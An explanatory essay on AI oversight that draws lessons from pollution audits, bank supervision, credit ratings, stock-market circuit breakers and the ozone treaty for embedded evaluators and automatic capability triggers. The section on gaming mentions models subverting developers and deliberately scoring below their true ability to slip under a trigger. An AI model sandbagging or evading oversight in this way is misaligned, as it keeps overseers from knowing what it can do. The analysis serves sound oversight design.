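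- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant.

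Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported honestly on the factories the researchers assigned to them, but kept distorting their reports on the factories that paid them directly. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' emissions also fell, by a modest 0.21 or so standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another). Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the board, which could close a factory or cut off its electricity, mainly punished extreme violations.

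The experiment introduced random assignment, the new pay and the repeat measurements together, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from each. Repeat measurements can be effective even when there are few of them. If engineers recheck one reading in five at random, there is an 89% chance that they will recheck at least one of an auditor's ten faked readings. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

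AI evaluators have a harder job than these auditors, because no instrument can measure a model's honesty the way a probe in a chimney measures emissions. But a second team can repeat many AI tests on the same version of a model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

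### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before the final version of the model existed. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn by testing only the model. Apollo, which checks models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, sells this kind of testing, but its argument is sound.

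On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can redact non-public information. It used that right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

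OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with separate jobs.

| Assessor | Job at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitors |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
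| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training |

Altman promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role was closer to contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

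The terms of METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI can be set beside a bank examiner's.

| | Examiner at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the examiner needs, by law | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected records for six weeks |
| Funding | A government agency | METR's donors | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing and workspace |
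| Publication | Findings mostly secret | METR publishes its assessments | A public report, but only on released models |
| Redaction | The bank has no say | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Stop authority | The agency can go as far as closure | None | None |

Unlike bank examiners, who have power but work mostly out of public view, AI evaluators have no power but can make some of their findings public. This publicity has already been useful. In May, before it had staff permanently inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little information about the overall risk.

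Access also lets evaluators compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is one of the conditions for crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

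The public learns less when a company controls what evaluators may publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which can be the most dangerous ones. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of an evaluator's work as essential.

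Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three people who said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, researchers at OpenAI may now hesitate to volunteer information to an evaluator.

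Critics of OpenAI's arrangement tend to overlook that Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Transluce can also bring the committee any dispute over access. This lets an evaluator with no power of its own report a bad result to people who can act on it, although the published terms don't oblige them to respond.

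### Who pays the evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the job.

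METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is evidence against the suspicion that METR is lenient with friends. Anthropic also does not fund METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and the Gujarat auditors show that people respond to such dependence even when they are capable of honest work.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old Gujarat system, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

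Money is not the obstacle to a pool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so Anthropic's share alone averages $200 million a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the developers pay into one fund, which an independent body would administer. They would also give the evaluators a short list of things they could stop:

- a training run above a set amount of computing power
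- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment

A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. This would not need a new law at first, because a company could grant these powers by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision began in a similar way, when New York's banks let their joint clearing house examine them and suspend those that failed. They expect the arrangement to need a law to last.

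### Licensed private inspectors

Governments struggle to pay for AI expertise, and private evaluators lack authority. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to combine government authority with private expertise. A government would set targets, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident. It would license private regulators and require every AI developer to hire one. The private regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and penalise violations. The government would check whether each regulator's clients met the targets, and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients did not.

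Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a ministry can. They would also compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, an advantage while nobody knows how to audit a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel includes such regulatory markets among its options for governments.

Credit-rating agencies show that outside inspection can fail. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If one agency was too strict, a bank could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Government rules had made the problem worse by requiring many investors to rely on ratings.

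Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody held the rating agencies accountable for results. American law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission little authority over them before 2006, and even afterwards barred it from regulating how they determined their ratings. In a regulatory market, an agency whose top-rated securities kept failing would lose its licence.

That answer works well for harms that happen often. A government could compare the crash rates of driverless cars under different private regulators within a year or two. But it would learn which regulator had been lax about a catastrophic risk only after the disaster. To judge the regulators before then, officials would have to use near misses and repeat tests of their clients' models, which takes the kind of expertise that Britain's AI Security Institute has built.

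The government could also assign auditors to developers, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors to factories. The final law called for a study instead, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028 and could try assigning the auditors, with far fewer companies to manage.

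### When inspection changes what a firm does

More inspections do not necessarily help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment by the Gujarat researchers, in which the pollution board inspected a random group of factories about twice as often as usual. Inspectors cited those factories for more violations, but the factories' average emissions hardly changed. On the extra visits, inspectors mostly found violations too small for the board to punish, and factories knew that a citation alone would do them little harm.

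Apollo Research accepts in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Inspectors need to be able to report bad news without losing their jobs, and companies need to expect a penalty if they don't act on it. AI evaluators come closest to that freedom when donors pay them. The threat of a penalty is mostly missing, because only embarrassment is certain and companies can redact some of what would embarrass them.

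Developers could impose part of that penalty on themselves by agreeing in advance that a serious unresolved finding would delay the next training run or release. The agreement would need a deadline, because inspectors can be right and still act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had power, secure pay and findings that proved correct, but they were still drafting a memorandum when the bank failed.

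## Rules that tighten or stop an activity without a new decision

An automatic trigger is a measured threshold, fixed in advance, that sets off a fixed response when it is crossed. People do the judging and deciding before a crisis, so that during one somebody only has to observe and act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, had to agree on how serious the problems were, and then on the wording of a memorandum, while the bank was getting worse. If a feedback loop has five steps that each work 90% of the time, settling the judging and deciding steps in advance raises the success rate of the whole loop from 59% to 73%, provided that the threshold was chosen well.

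### Stock-market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, and parts of the market stopped working because of the volume of orders. A presidential task force concluded that exchanges should plan pauses in trading instead of leaving them to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges introduced the first planned pauses a year later. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, explains how the current version works.

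A computer checks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, every second. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The short halts give traders time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive.

The breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading each time, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. Staff at the Chicago futures exchange halted trading by hand, which took about a minute longer.

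Prices fell further after each of the four halts but never reached the 13% level, and they were less volatile from second to second. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows what prices would have done without it. But the rule worked as its designers intended, and nobody had to decide during a panic whether to close the market.

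### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts, so capital absorbs losses before depositors do. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of bank supervision and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. Congress took away some of the regulators' discretion that year.

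Under the resulting rule, called "prompt corrective action", regulators sort banks by capital. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-adjusted assets has to produce a plan for raising more. The measures get harsher as capital shrinks. Once a bank's most solid capital falls to 2% of its total assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

The rule looked very successful at first. The number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though the GAO attributed this partly to a strong economy. But the GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that the rule acted too late in the financial crisis. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the threshold and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the government's deposit insurance fund money. The typical loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly less than the 29.1% at banks that failed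 without ever falling below the threshold.

The problem was that the rule relied on capital, which falls only after a bank admits its losses. The GAO had already warned in 1991 that capital lagged behind other signs of trouble. By early 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at healthy ones. Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks that the GAO reviewed on a watch list, typically 631 days before they failed. But the watch list did not force anyone to act, and capital, which did, was the last of these measures to move.

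Regulators still valued the rule. It gave state officials a reason to close a bank when they were under pressure to wait. The 90 days' notice also gave buyers time to inspect the bank, which raised their bids. Many banks kept extra capital to stay well above the threshold. A trigger can therefore improve behaviour without being activated, and counting only the banks that crossed the threshold misses this benefit.

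### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the century. A treaty amendment normally binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The protocol has a quicker procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Its members regularly review the science and try to agree on an "adjustment". If they cannot agree, a large enough majority can adopt one. The adjustment binds every member and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

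For example, members agreed on a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for all members on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Earlier adjustments, in 1990 and 1992, had turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. Members were still using the procedure in 2018 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 2018). The procedure is less automatic than a circuit breaker because governments still have to decide, but they do not need each national parliament's separate consent.

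The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

The procedure was only one reason for this success. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell substitutes, so a ban was less of a threat to their business. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Because the quick procedure works only for dangers already on the list, bringing these gases under the treaty in 2016 required an ordinary amendment that countries had to ratify.

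### Two clocks for AI

AI companies' safety frameworks already contain rules that look like triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these "if-then commitments" and notes that in 2025 several developers reported early-warning alerts or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The frameworks often define the response much less precisely than the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger a pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more definite, but it is an experiment, and its length does not depend on how long the checking takes.

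In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed making the next step depend on the checking. Each company would publish two numbers for every new generation of its AI, the time to build it and the time to check it. The time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review, whose contents must be set before it starts. The team would report what the system can now do, what people should no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

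If checking an AI system took longer than building it, that would be a warning, but it would not stop the company from going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason why an adequate review should always take less time than training. A completion rule, published in advance, could stop the company by listing what it must finish before the next important step, such as training a successor. Without such a rule, unanswered questions about one generation of systems pass to the next, and what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt" builds up.

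Suppose a company builds a model every four months and its only review team needs five months for each. The team falls another month behind with every model, so it starts reviewing the fifth on the day the company finishes the sixth. A completion rule would require the company to finish each review before the next training run, so it would have to wait or pay for more reviewers. This would give it a commercial reason to make reviews faster, which it lacks today.

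An outside supervisor would keep both clocks, check whether the company had met the conditions, and have the authority to stop it if it had not. The supervisor would publish any override and the reasons for it. An emergency stop would be short unless an independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. A company could publish the clocks and the rule on its own next week, but the authority to stop it would require a contract. Under the bills in Congress that require approval before release, by contrast, officials would have to make a new decision about each model.

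The proposal is untested, and three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it describes. The proposal also concedes that rules only move discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger. That is still an improvement if those people do their work before they know which product the rule will delay.

### Where to put the threshold

A trigger for a dangerous capability has to be set below the level that people want to avoid, because the capability keeps growing while they respond. If the capability doubles every T months and the response takes D months, the trigger should be set at 2^(−D/T) of that level, which is the inverse of the delay formula. For example, if the capability doubles every four months and a review takes two months, the trigger should be set at 2^(−2/4), or about 71%, of the level to be avoided.

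| Length of review | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 84% | 79% |
| 2 months | 82% | 71% | 62% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |

These figures assume a perfect measurement. When METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of its range was 2.3 times its best estimate. If a model could be 2.3 times as capable as its score indicates, the trigger has to fall from 71% to about 31%. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and adding two weeks to the response time lowers the trigger further, to about 28%.

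That is far below the dangerous level, and companies would object to reviewing so many harmless models. They could reduce the margin by pausing training before the review, just as a circuit breaker halts trading before people decide what to do. If crossing the threshold paused training at once, the capability would grow only during the two weeks of measurement, and the trigger could be set at 92% before the allowance for error. Each false alarm would be more disruptive, though, because it would interrupt work instead of only starting a review.

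The formula also assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in jumps as new models arrive. METR put OpenAI's o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5, released about four months later, at 214. If o3 had been at 70% of a forbidden level, just under the 71% trigger, GPT-5 would have been at about 124%. The trigger therefore requires tests during training as well as on finished models. Otherwise it can go off for the first time when the company already has the model it was supposed to prevent.

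### Gaming, stale thresholds and false alarms

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game the clocks "from the day they matter", for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it finishes on time. They propose that the supervisor keep the raw logs, time each stage of development separately and audit a sample of decisions. Exchanges tie their trigger to an index of 500 companies that an outside firm calculates, because an imbalance in one stock or fund could set off a narrower trigger by mistake. An AI trigger should similarly draw on several tests run by different people.

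Models could also game the trigger. METR already uses software and people to check its test runs for cheating, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doubts, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that today's safeguards will keep working once agents can understand them and plan around them. A trigger with no safety margin would miss a model that deliberately scored 20% below its true ability. The best response is to combine tests of ability with facts a model cannot influence, such as the computing power used to train it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing power. Unlike bank capital, computing power is a leading indicator, because a company has to plan how much it will use before training begins. But it is a crude indicator,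 because better methods keep getting more ability out of the same chips.

Thresholds also become outdated. The exchanges first set theirs as a number of points on the Dow Jones index, and as the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. They have since both raised and lowered the thresholds.

| Rule introduced | Size of fall that halted trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
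| 1988 | 12% and 19% at the time | Never tripped |
| January 1997 | 5.4% and 8.5% at the time | Closed the market in October 1997 after falls of only 4.5% and then 7.2% |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Did not trip in May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Tripped four times in March 2020 |

Staff of the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, pointed out that on 11 earlier days since 1945 the market had fallen as far as it had at the first halt in October 1997. A rule meant for emergencies had started to halt trading on ordinary bad days. AI thresholds would become outdated much faster. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the change would have set off a three-hour trigger even though the model was the same. If progress doubled in speed, as METR estimates it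 has at Anthropic, a four-month doubling time would become two months and the 71% trigger would have to drop to 50%.

The exchanges solved this by fixing a percentage and recalculating the levels every day. An AI rule could likewise fix the formula and the margin for error, and let an outside body update the doubling time every few months. Regular practice also helps, and in 2022 the SEC approved rules that require exchanges to take part in tests of the circuit breakers and to analyse every real halt.

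Updating is no help if the tests can no longer measure the best models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that early that year the best models could already do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. A sensible rule would treat a model as over the threshold when the tests can't give a reliable result. The developer would then have to show that its model was below the threshold, and would have a reason to pay for better tests.

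This would cause more false alarms, and China's experience shows how quickly those can get a rule suspended. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after the opening. The regulator then suspended it, saying that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) noted that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer, so its designers could have found the problem by testing it on past prices.

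Critics also blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before trading is halted and so trigger the halt themselves. Economists disagree about whether this happened in China, and the MWCB Working Group found no sign of it in March 2020. A similar effect could still be a problem for AI, because a company that saw a threshold approaching might rush to finish a training run before the trigger stopped it.

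Even a good test raises many false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 14 models, of which nine or ten are safe. If an equally good, independent test has to confirm each alarm, only about five remain, and four of those are real. But the two tests together miss about one dangerous model in five, instead of one in ten. The first alarm should therefore trigger a response that causes little disruption and is easy to undo, like a 15-minute halt, and only a confirmed alarm should trigger a more disruptive one.

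A badly chosen measure can do more damage than random error. If benchmarks overstate the time horizon of OpenAI's models 33-fold, as Naam's comparison with real work suggests, a trigger based on them would go off five doublings early, or 20 months early if the time horizon doubles every four months. The GAO saw the same difficulty in banking, where the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the harm a trigger is meant to prevent would be irreversible, a long run of false alarms may still be worth tolerating, but the designers should say so publicly before the first false alarm.

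### Repeal and rivals

China dropped its circuit breaker within a week, and the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules days before they would have applied. People can repeal any rule they made. But a trigger changes who has to act, because once it is law, the people who want to continue the activity need a majority. That probably helps explain why the 1991 bank rule is still in force, although it was inconvenient for hundreds of banks during the crisis.

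A contract is easier to escape. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing a stop to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to refuse to deal with any company that leaves, but they think this would bind only companies willing to comply.

Rival states are the hardest case. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that nobody gives up a lead alone. The ozone treaty similarly took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it. An AI agreement could base its condition on a share of the world's advanced AI chips, which few companies can make.

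In that respect AI resembles CFCs, but governments want AI for their armies as well as their economies, and its makers have no substitute to sell. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for outsiders to measure. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell.
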